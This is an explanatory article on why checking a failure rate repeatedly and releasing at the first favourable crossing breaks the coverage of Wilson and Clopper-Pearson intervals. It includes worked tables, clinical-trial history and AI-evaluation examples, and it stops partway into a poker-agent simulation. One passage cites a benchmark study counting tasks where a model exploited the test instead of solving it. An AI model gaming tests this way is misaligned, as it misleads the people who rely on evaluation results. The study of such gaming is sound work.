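# Why repeated looks at a failure rate invalidate fixed-sample confidence intervals, and what this means for release gates

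## What do Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals promise?

A release gate is a rule that uses measured results to decide whether to release, hold or roll back a system. Software teams run such gates on new builds, and developers of AI systems now do the same. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression tests of AI agents, defines a deployment gate as a function that maps test verdicts to deployment, blocking or review by a person. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for applications built on large language models that compares each build with fixed thresholds, including a safety pass rate of at least 95%.

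A threshold of this kind applies to the long-run failure rate, which nobody can observe directly. A system that passes 19 of 20 test runs might have a true failure rate of 2% or 15%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed from the data by a method that captures the true rate with a stated probability. A cautious gate compares its threshold with the unfavourable end of the range rather than the observed rate. Two common choices, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, require that the number of runs not depend on the results. At many gates, teams break this condition by checking results as they arrive and acting the first time the interval clears the threshold.

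### Trials, failures and coverage

Call one run of the system a trial, and a run that goes wrong a failure. Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability *p*, whatever happened in the other trials. This *p* is the failure rate. If a team decides on *n* trials before the first one starts, the number of failures *X* follows the binomial distribution:

$$P_p(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

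The factor with the powers is the probability of any particular sequence of *n* trials with *k* failures. The binomial coefficient counts all such sequences, including those in which the early trials looked so good or so bad that a team checking the results would have stopped.

The binomial model also assumes independence and a constant rate, and neither is guaranteed. Ten near-copies of one prompt carry less information than ten different prompts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated texts clustered by author and found that the usual formulas are accurate only after a correction to the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom.

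Coverage is the probability, over repetitions of the whole procedure, that the reported interval contains the true rate. Anglin computes it by fixing a true rate, drawing many samples of size *n*, building an interval from each, and counting the share of intervals that contain the rate. For a 95% method, that share should be about 0.95. If 29 trials without a failure give an interval from 0 to 9.8%, the true rate either lies in that interval or does not, and the 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many repetitions. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, write coverage as C(*p*, *n*), a function of the true rate and the sample size that makes no allowance for a sample size that depends on the data.

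### Two ways to invert a test

Both intervals are constructed by testing every candidate value of *p* and keeping those under which the observed count would not be too surprising. A gate on a failure rate only has to check whether the rate could be too high, so it needs the upper bound of a one-sided interval, and the whole 5% allowance for error goes to that side.

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, worked with the binomial distribution itself. After *x* failures in *n* trials, a candidate *p* survives if the probability of *x* or fewer failures under it is more than 5%. That probability shrinks as *p* grows, so the survivors end at a single value *U*, the upper bound, which solves

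$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,U^k(1-U)^{n-k}=0.05$$

Software usually computes *U* as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*, which gives the same number.

For a given true rate *p*, let *c* be the largest count for which the probability of *c* or fewer failures is at most 5%. The bound is at or below *p* only when the observed count is *c* or less, which happens at most 5% of the time. If even zero failures has a probability above 5%, no such *c* exists and the bound is always above *p*. This proves the guarantee without approximation, but every probability used is a binomial probability for one particular sample size *n*.

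Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, used the normal approximation instead. A candidate *p* survives if the observed rate *x*/*n* lies no more than *z* standard errors below it, where *z* = 1.645 leaves 5% in one tail of the normal curve. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), computed at the candidate *p*. Setting the distance equal to *z* standard errors and squaring gives a quadratic equation, whose larger root is the upper bound:

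$$U_W=\frac{x+\frac{z^2}{2}+z\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}}{n+z^2}$$

The two-sided 95% interval, the version that most papers print, uses both roots and *z* = 1.96.

The older textbook formula, the Wald interval, instead uses the observed rate to calculate the standard error, which makes it unreliable for rare failures. With no failures, or only failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in text from language models, gives this as its reason for preferring Wilson, noting that 180 failures in 180 trials would produce a Wald interval from 100% to 100%. More data does not reliably help. Brown and colleagues calculated that, at a true rate of 0.5%, the nominal 95% Wald interval covers the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592.

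Both the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas treat *n* as a constant that the user supplies. For example, *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026), which counts how often chatbots claim abilities they lack, used 100 sessions in every condition, so the Wilson interval depends only on the count, and one table covers all the results. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) used 10 trials throughout and could list all eleven possible intervals, one for each count from 0 to 10. Using such a table means assuming that the experimenters would have run exactly 10 trials whatever the first few had shown.

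The Clopper-Pearson guarantee still holds when the sample size varies for reasons unrelated to the results. If a machine breaks down after 60 trials instead of 80, the guarantee holds at 60 as it would have at 80, so it also holds on average over breakdowns. This reasoning doesn't cover a gate that stops because the record looks good, since its sample size depends on the results.

### A clean record

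With zero failures, the Clopper-Pearson equation reduces to (1 − *U*)^*n* = 0.05, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This bound is 10.1% after 28 trials and 9.8% after 29. The Wilson upper bound simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which is 10.1% after 24 trials and 9.8% after 25. Showing that the failure rate is below 10% therefore takes 29 trials without a failure using Clopper-Pearson and 25 using Wilson.

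Safety testers use the same arithmetic at lower rates. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a test needs 299 prompts for a model with a 1% harm rate to have less than a 5% chance of passing with no failures. Kaur credits the zero-failure rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided interval also matters. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval leaves only 2.5% in its tail, so it needs 36 clean trials to fall below 10%. A team that uses the two-sided interval after a mixed record and the one-sided interval after a clean one gets neither interval's coverage guarantee. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, removed a special case from its algorithm in 2007 because it produced coverage below 95% for some true rates. According to the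 calculator's author, the user must choose one side or two beforehand and keep to that choice whatever the count.

When there are failures, a larger sample is needed to bring the bound below 10%. For each number of failures, the table gives the smallest sample size that does this, and the probability that a system with a true failure rate of exactly 10% has that many failures or fewer in a sample of that size.

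| Failures | Trials needed, Clopper-Pearson | Probability at *p* = 10% | Trials needed, Wilson | Probability at *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 25 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 42 | 6.8% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 58 | 6.2% |

### How well the intervals keep their word at a fixed sample size

The Clopper-Pearson entries stay under 5%, as the derivation requires, but the Wilson entries do not, even without repeated looks. If a team fixes 25 trials in advance and computes the Wilson bound once, after running them all, a system that fails 10% of the time has a 7.2% chance of showing no failures, which puts the bound below its true rate.

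Brown and colleagues measured the same trade-off across the whole range of rates for two-sided intervals. The Wilson interval's average coverage is close to 95%, but coverage dips at particular rates. For large samples, the worst-case coverage approaches 92% when at least one failure is expected and 93.8% when at least ten are. In a narrow range of rates closer to zero, coverage drops as low as 83.8%. This drop occurs because the interval's lower bound is too high after a single failure, so the drop does not affect a gate that uses only the upper bound.

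Their other figures do not transfer so easily to one-sided bounds. Brown and colleagues point out that the skew of the binomial distribution can cause larger errors there than in two-sided intervals, and *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) also treats the one-sided problem as harder. For a gate, it is safer to calculate the error at its own threshold, as in the table, than to rely on a general verdict on the method.

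The dips occur because failures come in whole numbers, so coverage drops suddenly whenever one more failure becomes tolerable. At 41 trials, only a clean record brings the Wilson bound under 10%, and a system with a true failure rate of exactly 10% produces one with probability 1.3%. At 42 trials, a single failure is also allowed, and the probability of passing rises to 6.8%. Clopper-Pearson coverage drops in the same way. At 28 trials, no possible record puts the bound below 10%, so coverage at that rate is 100%. At 29 trials, it is 95.3%. Coverage is therefore lowest at the sample sizes where a given number of failures first becomes good enough for release.

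Statisticians disagree about which interval to prefer. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" and recommend it only to those who insist that coverage never fall below the stated level. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, agrees that this guarantee means wider intervals or larger samples, but notes that some regulators require it and that the binomial model, unlike most statistical models, is often an accurate description and not just an approximation. With a 10% threshold and no observed failures, Clopper-Pearson needs four more trials than Wilson. That seems acceptable for a release gate, where the errors that matter are those made on systems at or just above the limit, and good average coverage over all possible failure rates does little to prevent them.

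### The running gate

Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are a standard way to report rates for AI systems in papers that report uncertainty. Not all papers do. In an informal search of psychology articles that used language models, Anglin found that fewer than half reported it. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave 95% Wilson intervals for the share of passed tasks in which a model had exploited the test instead of solving the problem. They found no such case for GPT-6 Astra in 96 tasks on one coding benchmark, so the interval's upper end is 3.8%.

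A gate also acts on the bound. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate below 10%. The running gate releases the system as soon as the one-sided 95% upper bound is below 10%. A look is any check of the accumulated data at which the gate could release the system. A false release is the release of a system that fails the requirement because its true failure rate is 10% or more.

With a single look at a sample size chosen in advance, the Clopper-Pearson version keeps the probability of a false release within 5%. A team that commits to 29 trials and releases only if none fails will release a system with a true failure rate of exactly 10% with probability 4.7%, and one with a rate of 15% with probability 0.9%. İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, applied a similar criterion to software that checks sensor-wiring plans written by a small language model. He set a limit of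 5% wrong plans among those released before anyone built the benchmark, and applied it once. None of the 83 released plans was wrong, which gives an upper bound of 3.5%. He presents the bound as a diagnostic that assumes independent tasks from one distribution. He did not extend it to a later campaign on other tasks, in which one of 146 released plans was wrong.

The running gate is not limited to a single reading. With the Clopper-Pearson interval, it can release at trial 29 if there have been no failures, at trial 46 if there has been one, at trial 61 if there have been two, and so on for as long as the trials continue.

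## Why does the promise fail when a gate acts at the first crossing?

The running gate checks a system several times, each time using a bound that would be valid if that were the only look. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 10% is falsely released if its record is good enough at any one look. The total probability of a false release is therefore higher than the probability of passing at any single look.

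### A separate guarantee for each sample size

Let *U*ₙ be the Clopper-Pearson upper bound after *n* trials. For every *n* and every true rate *p*,

$$P_p(U_n<p)\le 0.05$$

The guarantee holds for each *n* separately, and the runs in which the bound is too low can differ from one *n* to another. One run can have a bound that is too low at trial 29 but not at trial 46, and another run can have the reverse. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013), which derives stopping rules from Clopper-Pearson intervals, therefore writes the guarantee as one inequality per stage.

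The running gate ends the trials at the first *n* for which *U*ₙ is below 10%. Statisticians call such a sample size a stopping time, because the decision to stop at trial *n* uses only the data seen up to trial *n*. If *p* is exactly 10%, a false release occurs when the bound is below *p* at any look, so its probability is that of a union of events:

$$P_p(\text{false release})=P_p\Big(\bigcup_{n}\{U_n<p\}\Big)$$

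The probability that at least one of several events happens is at least that of the most probable event, and at most the sum of all their probabilities. The 5% limit applies to each event separately, so it doesn't keep the probability that at least one happens to 5%.

*Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (Ham, Lindon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about online experiments that managers monitor as results arrive. Even if the interval at each time has its stated coverage, there is no reason to expect all the intervals to contain the truth at once with that probability. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) distinguishes a guarantee at each fixed sample size from one at every stopping time. The second is equivalent to requiring that all the intervals in the series contain the true value at once with the stated probability.

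The requirement is so strict because a guarantee for every stopping time must hold even for the rule "stop at the first interval that misses the true value." Nobody could follow this rule on purpose, since it requires knowing the true value. But when the true failure rate is 10%, the running gate happens to follow it, because the gate's threshold equals the true rate. The gate then ends the trials at the first sample size where the bound is wrong.

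If the true failure rate is 10%, a false release occurs exactly when the reported interval misses the true rate. When the gate releases the system, the interval runs from 0 to a bound below 10%, so it misses the true rate. If the trials reach the last look without a release, the bound is still at least 10%, so the interval contains the true rate. For a worse system, the interval can also miss without a release. If the true rate is 12%, the interval misses it at every release, but it also misses if the trials end without a release and with a bound of 11%.

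### Counting the ways to a false release

For the running gate, we can calculate the size of the union exactly. If a system has a true failure rate of 10% and we follow it to trial 89, the gate can release it at trial 29, 46, 61, 76 or 89, with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 failures respectively. Looks at other trials make no difference. Between trials 29 and 46, for example, only a system with no failures could pass, and the gate would already have released it at trial 29.

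At trial 29, only one sequence of results leads to a release, and its probability is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%.

At trial 46, the gate releases a system it hasn't already released if there has been exactly one failure. That failure must have come in the first 29 trials, because otherwise the gate would have released the system after 29 clean trials. The failure therefore has 29 possible positions. Each resulting sequence has probability 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or about 0.087%, and together they add 2.5 percentage points to the probability of release.

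To pass for the first time at trial 61, a system must have exactly two failures. Both must lie in the first 46 trials, because a system with at most one failure by trial 46 would already have passed. Likewise, at least one must lie in the first 29. There are 1,035 ways to place two failures in 46 trials, and in 136 of them both fall between trials 30 and 46. The remaining 899 arrangements each have probability 0.1² × 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.002%, which adds another 1.8%.

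The same counting gives the last two rows of the table. The third column shows how often the system would pass if that trial were the only look. The fourth compares the number of arrangements that can still occur under the running gate with the number that the binomial formula counts.

| Trial | Failures | Chance of passing if this is the only look | Arrangements that remain, out of all | Chance of first release here | Total so far |
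|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 1 of 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 29 of 46 | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 899 of 1,830 | 1.8% | 9.0% |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 27,985 of 70,300 | 1.3% | 10.3% |
| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 892,475 of 2,441,626 | 1.2% | 11.5% |

The gate has an 11.5% chance of releasing the system by trial 89, more than twice the stated 5%. Equivalently, if the trials end there, the reported interval contains the true failure rate with probability 88.5%.

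This is also the highest probability of a false release by that trial for any system that fails the requirement. A sequence with *k* failures in *n* trials has probability *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which falls as *p* rises above *k*/*n*. At the five release points, *k*/*n* is at most 4.5%, so every sequence that leads to a release becomes less likely as the true rate rises beyond 10%.

The five single-look probabilities add up to 24.1%. If each look used fresh trials, the chance of at least one pass would be 21.9%. The actual chance is much lower because the looks share data. A system that passes at trial 29 is more likely to pass at trial 46, so the two passes often occur in the same run and count only once. But if testing continued, 52% of the runs that pass at trial 29 would have at least two failures by trial 46, which would put the bound back above 10%. Those failures are never observed because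 the gate stops testing and releases the system at trial 29. A run that doesn't pass at trial 29 but does at trial 46 also ends in a release, because one pass at any look is enough.

When a gate acts at the first crossing, the sample size depends on the results, so it is related to whether the interval misses the true rate. Suppose that the team makes trial 89 its last look. Among the runs of this system that end at trial 29, 46, 61 or 76, every reported interval misses the true rate, because only a release ends a run early. Among those that reach trial 89, 1.3% of the intervals miss. The guarantee of a fixed-sample interval assumes that the sample size was chosen before the data were seen, and the interval is calculated the same way for 29 trials however the team arrived at that number. Under the running gate, a run stops at trial 29 only if no failure has occurred.

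A team can get the same result without a formal plan to stop early. Suppose it commits to 29 trials, sees one failure, and decides to run 17 more. If none of those fail, the bound at trial 46 is below 10% and the team releases the system. The team's false-release probability is 7.2%, the total in the table's second row. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, calls such a decision to collect more data "optional continuation" and reserves "optional stopping" for ending a fully planned study early. The distinction matters for some statistical theory, but both kinds of decision produce the same 7.2% here. Below, "optional stopping" means ending data collection at any time that depends on the data.

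### The observed rate at release

The observed failure rate at release is also too low. The true rate is 10%, but the observed rate at the five release points is 0%, 2.2%, 3.3%, 3.9% or 4.5%. The average, weighted by how often the gate releases at each point, is 1.9%. A team that used this average to forecast failures would expect about 19 in the next 1,000 runs and get about 100.

Repeated looks account for only part of this gap. Any test that passes systems with low observed failure rates tends to pass them when the observed rate is below the true rate. If the team looked only once, at trial 89, the runs that passed would have an average observed rate of 3.9%, also far below the true rate of 10%. But at a fixed sample size, the higher rates in the runs that fail the test bring the average over all runs to exactly 10%.

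Under the running gate, the runs that never lead to a release no longer fully offset the low observed rates in the runs that do. When the last look is at trial 89, the unreleased runs have an average observed rate of 10.5%, and the average over all runs is about 9.5%.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for this kind of bias. If *T* is the stopping time and *p̂* the observed rate at that time, then

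$$E[\hat p]-p=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p,\,T)}{E[T]}$$

Under the running gate, shorter runs tend to have lower observed failure rates. This positive covariance between run length and observed rate biases the observed rate downward. A long streak of good luck ends the trials, so no later results dilute it as they would a long streak of bad luck at the start.

The formula follows from Wald's identity, by which the expected number of failures at a stopping time is *p* times the expected number of trials. With a last look at trial 89, the gate uses 84.4 trials and finds 8.44 failures on average. If a company ran the gate on many systems that all failed 10% of the time, total failures divided by total trials would be 10% in the long run, provided the totals included the systems that the gate held back. Averaging the observed rates of the runs would give 9.5%, because a lucky run of 29 trials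 would count as much as an ordinary run of 89.

The direction of the bias depends on what ends the trials. Shin and his coauthors analyze a rule that stops at the first event of interest. If that event is a failure and the true failure rate is 10%, the observed rate averages about 25.6%, because a failure on the first trial produces an estimate of 100%. A rule that rolls a system back at its first failure would therefore make systems look worse than they are. They also cite a 1968 theorem by Starr and Woodroofe, which shows that if an experimenter stops when the sample mean rises above a boundary, and is certain to stop eventually, the mean at that moment is too high on average, whatever the shape of the boundary. If the mean must instead fall below the boundary, as in a release gate, it is too low on average.

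The unreleased runs are biased the other way. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) describes a company that tests versions of an online service and keeps those whose average revenue crosses an upper boundary. The observed averages for the rejected versions are too low, although the averages over all versions are too high. If the company considered only the overall bias, it might wrongly conclude that the rejected versions are even worse than they look. Similarly, if many systems like the one in the running gate went through it, a system held back at trial 89 would probably be somewhat better than its observed rate suggests.

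### From card guessing to the law of the iterated logarithm

The term "optional stopping" comes from research on extrasensory perception. According to Shafer, the mathematician Joseph Albert Greenwood introduced it in 1938 while looking for a way to adjust the results of Joseph Rhine's laboratory. Rhine stopped testing each subject once the success rate seemed statistically significant, then combined the scores of successive subjects. Each score therefore came from a favourable moment in that subject's record, and combining the scores could not remove this upward bias.

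William Feller brought the problem to wider attention in a 1940 critique of the card-guessing experiments. Diaconis (1978), in *Statistical Problems in ESP Research*, concluded that several of Feller's other objections were wrong. For example, Feller took long runs of matching symbols in the order of the cards before and after shuffling as evidence of poor shuffling, but Greenwood and Stuart had shown that such runs are inevitable in a deck with five copies of each symbol. The argument about stopping doesn't depend on how well the cards were shuffled.

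Diaconis, a magician as well as a statistician, also described a related error he saw at a demonstration at Harvard in 1972. The performer asked onlookers to name two cards and then had them turn over two decks in parallel. He never specified what would count as a success, so he could end the experiment at whichever striking coincidence came first. Diaconis calculated that the chance of at least one such coincidence was greater than one in eight. Having several possible outcomes count raised the performer's chance of success, just as having several possible stopping times raises the running gate's chance of a crossing.

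The five release points up to trial 89 gave a false-release probability of 11.5%, and later points add to it. With no limit on the number of looks, the probability reaches 1 for a system with a true failure rate of exactly 10%. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) showed this for a standard test of whether the mean of normally distributed data is above zero. The test rejects zero if the sum of *n* observations exceeds *a*√*n*, meaning that the sample mean is more than *a* standard errors above zero. With *a* = 3.09, a single test at a fixed sample size wrongly rejects a true mean of zero about once in 1,000 times. But an experimenter who can keep sampling until the test rejects is certain to get a rejection eventually, however large *a* is.

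The reason is the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about the largest fluctuations of a random sum. For the number of failures *X*ₙ in *n* trials, it states that with probability 1

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{np-X_n}{\sqrt{2\,n\,p(1-p)\,\ln\ln n}}=1$$

The numerator is the shortfall, the amount by which the count falls below its expected value. Dividing it by √(*np*(1 − *p*)) expresses it in standard errors. By the theorem, the largest shortfalls keep returning to about √(2 ln ln *n*) standard errors as *n* grows. That level increases without limit, so the shortfall exceeds any fixed number of standard errors infinitely often. In large samples, the Clopper-Pearson gate releases a system when the count is more than about 1.645 standard errors below the count expected at a 10% failure rate. The gate will therefore eventually release a system whose true failure rate is 10%.

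Suppose a team checks the failure rate after 100 trials, 10,000 trials, 1,000,000 trials and so on, with 100 times as much data each time. The earlier trials make up only 1% of the data at each new look, so the result is almost independent of the previous ones. Measured in standard errors, successive readings have a correlation of 0.1. At every look there is therefore a nearly fresh chance of about 5% that the bound is too low. If the looks continue without limit, the bound will eventually be too low at one of them, even though it is too low in only about 5% of runs at any particular look.

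The growth is slow because each nearly fresh chance on the same schedule requires a hundredfold increase in the number of trials. Looks in between add chances, but they reuse most of the data from neighbouring looks. The iterated logarithm also grows slowly. √(2 ln ln *n*) is 1.97 at a thousand trials, 2.29 at a million and 2.46 at a billion. These values describe the long-run size of the largest fluctuations and don't predict when a particular run will cross. Many runs cross early, when a few lucky trials still make up most of the data. In an example from Ham and colleagues, testing at the 10% level after every new observation gives about a 70% probability of a false finding within the first 500 observations.

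If a system's true failure rate is 10% or higher, it is certain to pass eventually only when the rate is exactly 10%. At 12%, failures accumulate faster than the gate allows, and after enough trials the upper bound stays above 10% permanently. Such a system can pass only if it has unusually few failures early on, and the probability that this ever happens is below 1. Coverage fails more generally, because each interval must contain the true rate, whatever that rate is. For any true rate strictly between 0 and 1, a team that recorded the Clopper-Pearson upper bound after every trial would eventually record one below the true rate.

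Widening the intervals by a constant factor does not solve this. Wang and Ramdas give the example of intervals from Chebyshev's inequality, a cautious bound that requires only a limit on the variance. At the 95% level, these extend almost 4.5 standard errors to each side, but with probability 1, one of them still misses the true mean at some sample size. A bound that stays valid at every look must be wider by a factor that grows with the number of trials, though it can grow as slowly as the iterated logarithm.

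Robbins thought the simplest protection was to fix the sample size in advance, but that this was often too rigid in practice. He therefore also suggested setting a lower and an upper limit on *n*, and derived a bound on the probability of a crossing between them. The bound depends on the ratio of the two limits and is useful when that ratio is not too large. This fits the sparse schedule, where the number of fresh chances depended on how many times the sample had multiplied. Robbins also did not think that optional stopping required bad faith, noting that the experimenter and the statistician to be deceived "are often the same person".

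### Watching without acting

Peeking at results invalidates the interval only when the team uses them to decide when to stop. If a team fixes 89 trials in advance, displays the bound after every trial, and decides only at trial 89, the number of failures still follows the binomial distribution, and a system with a true failure rate of 10% still passes with probability 5.0%.

Every run that passes at trial 89 under the fixed plan also leads to a release under the running gate, at that trial or earlier. The gate's additional false releases, 6.5 percentage points of the 11.5%, come from runs that would have had five or more failures by trial 89, so more than half of the systems that the gate wrongly releases would have failed the single check at the end.

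The team has to keep to the plan even when early results look good enough to stop. Suppose it intends to run 89 trials but would have released the system at trial 29 if it had seen no failures. It sees one failure, so it runs all 89. Its reported sample size matches the fixed plan, but the false-release probability of its procedure includes the 4.7% of runs that would have ended at trial 29. Coverage therefore depends on what the team would have done with other results, and the usual evidence for that is a plan written before the first trial.

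Looking at the results must also not change the system or the trials. If an engineer sees two failures and repairs the software, the later trials have a different failure rate. If a tester responds to early failures by choosing easier prompts, the sample no longer represents the intended use. In both cases the binomial formula fails even with a fixed number of trials, so the problem is separate from stopping.

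Some early actions do not weaken the false-release guarantee. Suppose that the plan allows a release only at trial 89, with at most four failures. Once a fifth failure occurs, no later result can lead to a release, so the team can end the trials and hold the system, which is the same decision it would have reached at trial 89. The team could also hold the system before a fifth failure, perhaps because four of the first ten trials failed. Such a hold can only prevent a release, so it cannot raise the false-release probability. It does raise the chance of rejecting a good system, and the failure rate observed at that point will overestimate the true rate on average.

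Another kind of stopping rule uses the data but doesn't favor a low failure rate. For example, a team might continue testing until its interval is narrow enough, wherever the interval lies. Yaacoub, Goldsman and colleagues show in *Tandem-width Sequential Confidence Intervals for a Bernoulli Proportion* that this fails badly if the rule uses the Wald interval and permits a stop after one trial. Testing then always stops after the first trial, because a single result gives a Wald interval of zero width.

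Yaacoub and colleagues describe a better version of the rule, by Frey, which smooths the estimate so that it cannot be 0% or 100% and needs only a modest correction. To achieve 95% coverage with an interval that extends 10 percentage points to each side, Frey's rule has to use an error level of 3.56% instead of 5%. If the interval extends only one point to each side, 4.87% is enough. For their own similar rule, Yaacoub and colleagues prove that the correction disappears as the required width shrinks towards zero. A rule that stops at a set precision ends lucky and unlucky runs alike once they contain enough data, whereas the running gate ends a run early only if the bound has fallen below 10%. If the system's true rate is 10% or more, every such early stop is an error.

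## How large is the error, and what changes it?

The running gate's 11.5% applies to one threshold, one kind of interval and a last look at trial 89. Statisticians have calculated the error of many other designs since the 1960s, mostly for clinical trials. Depending on the design, a stated error of 5% can actually be 5.5% or more than 60%.

### Looks at equal intervals

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a survey of 40 cancer trials. In 33 of them, the investigators had analyzed the results before the trial ended, most often every four or six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

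Pocock tabulated how often a comparison of two equally good treatments reaches significance on at least one look. The table assumes normally distributed responses with known variance, the same number of new patients before each look, and a two-sided test at the 5% level at each look.

| Looks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 5% | 8% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 53% |

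Early looks add the most to the chance that at least one interval misses the true failure rate. If looks are evenly spaced, the second doubles the data, so its result can differ substantially from the first. The hundredth adds only about 1% more data, so its result is nearly the same as the ninety-ninth. As the number of looks grows without limit, the chance of at least one miss approaches 100%, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

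The table leaves out the number of patients because, on normal data with a known variance, the correlation between two looks depends only on the ratio of their sample sizes. Ten equally spaced looks therefore carry the same risk with 40 patients in total as with 4,000. Freuli, Noventa and Lombardi (2026), in *New frontiers in the p-hacking practices*, calculated the error for *t*-tests, which estimate the variance from the data. With total samples of 40, 80, 160 and 320 and up to ten analyses each, the error rose with the number of analyses at every sample size.

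These figures are widely cited, but not always accurately. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit a two-page note by McPherson with bringing them to clinicians, including the result that ten unadjusted tests raise a 5% error to nearly 20%. Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, repeat Pocock's values for 2, 5, 20 and 100 tests. But the current reporting guideline for randomised trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, gives about 19% for five interim analyses. In Pocock's table, five looks give 14% and ten give 19%. Adding a final analysis to the five interim ones would make six looks, still too few to reach 19%.

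### A test after every coin toss

A failure rate is a proportion, and Pocock's table is for normal data. His statement that "broadly similar results hold for any type of response variable" is a poor guide when a team has few trials and tests the proportion after each one. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated this case exactly, using a true rate of one half and a two-sided 5% test of that rate after every observation. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003) prints their results beside those for normal data. Statistics in Seattle's 2014 blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* repeated the binomial calculation by simulation, with 10,000 runs for each entry.

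| Trials, with a test after each | Fair coin, exact | Fair coin, simulated | Normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.7% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 10.0% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 17.3% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The simulated values are within 0.7 percentage points of the exact ones. The simulation's code runs one toss past each limit, which makes little difference. By 150 tosses, the simulated error is about 26%.

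The coin's figures are lower because counts are whole numbers, and at many looks no possible count leads to a new rejection. After five tosses, even five identical results have a two-sided probability of 6.3%, so the test cannot reject. Six identical results in six tosses have a probability of 3.1%, so it can. The next new rejection is possible at toss 9, with eight results of one kind and one of the other. The odd result must be among the first six tosses, or the test would have rejected at toss 6. It can be heads or tails in any of those six positions, which gives 12 of the 512 possible sequences and adds 2.3 percentage points. The total is then 5.5%, and toss 10 adds nothing.

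Of the first 20 looks, only those at tosses 6, 9, 12, 15, 17 and 20 can end the experiment. Each of these six, taken alone, has an error between 3.1% and 4.9%, below the allowed 5%. On normal data, the test can reject at every look, and each look taken alone has an error of exactly 5%.

### Is Clopper-Pearson conservative enough to absorb peeking?

A team that uses Clopper-Pearson intervals already has a safety margin when the sample size is fixed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which compares intervals for small evaluations of language models, and *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) both describe Clopper-Pearson as conservative.

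The margin can offset most of the error when there are only a few looks at convenient times. Suppose a team looks at the running gate's data only at trials 29 and 58. At trial 58 the bound is below 10% only if there has been at most one failure, which has a probability of 1.7% when the true rate is 10%. The two looks together give a false-release probability of 5.4%. If the team moves the second look to trial 61, two failures become acceptable and the probability rises to 7.9%, close to Pocock's 8% for two looks.

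A gate that checks the bound after every trial gets no such benefit. It can release a system only at trials where one more failure has just become acceptable, and those trials have almost no margin. The margin is large at trial 58, but any system that could pass then would already have passed by trial 46.

The discreteness delays the error. The Clopper-Pearson gate cannot release anything in the first 28 trials, and its false-release probability stays below 5% until trial 46. If testing continues beyond trial 89, the next release points are trials 103, 116, 129 and 142. They add 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 percentage points to the false-release probability, which is 14.5% by trial 150.

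The coin's error shows the same delay, reaching 28% of the normal figure after 10 tosses and 61% after 100. As the sample grows, one more failure moves the result by a smaller fraction of a standard error, so these steps hold the error down less.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is more cautious than the Wilson interval and reduces the error. A running gate that uses the one-sided Wilson bound reaches each of its first five release points three or four trials sooner than one that uses Clopper-Pearson. By the same count of sequences, its false-release probability by trial 89 is 15.3%, compared with 11.5% for Clopper-Pearson, which is still more than twice the stated error.

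### A simulated leaderboard of poker agents

A simulation in *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) shows how large the error can become when a team reads an approximate interval thousands of times. The paper examines how to decide which of two game-playing agents is stronger without playing more games than necessary. Its data come from 71,439 hands of two-player poker, which 15 configurations of agents based on language models played against the same opponent. A tool called AIVAT corrected the winnings for part of the luck in each hand.

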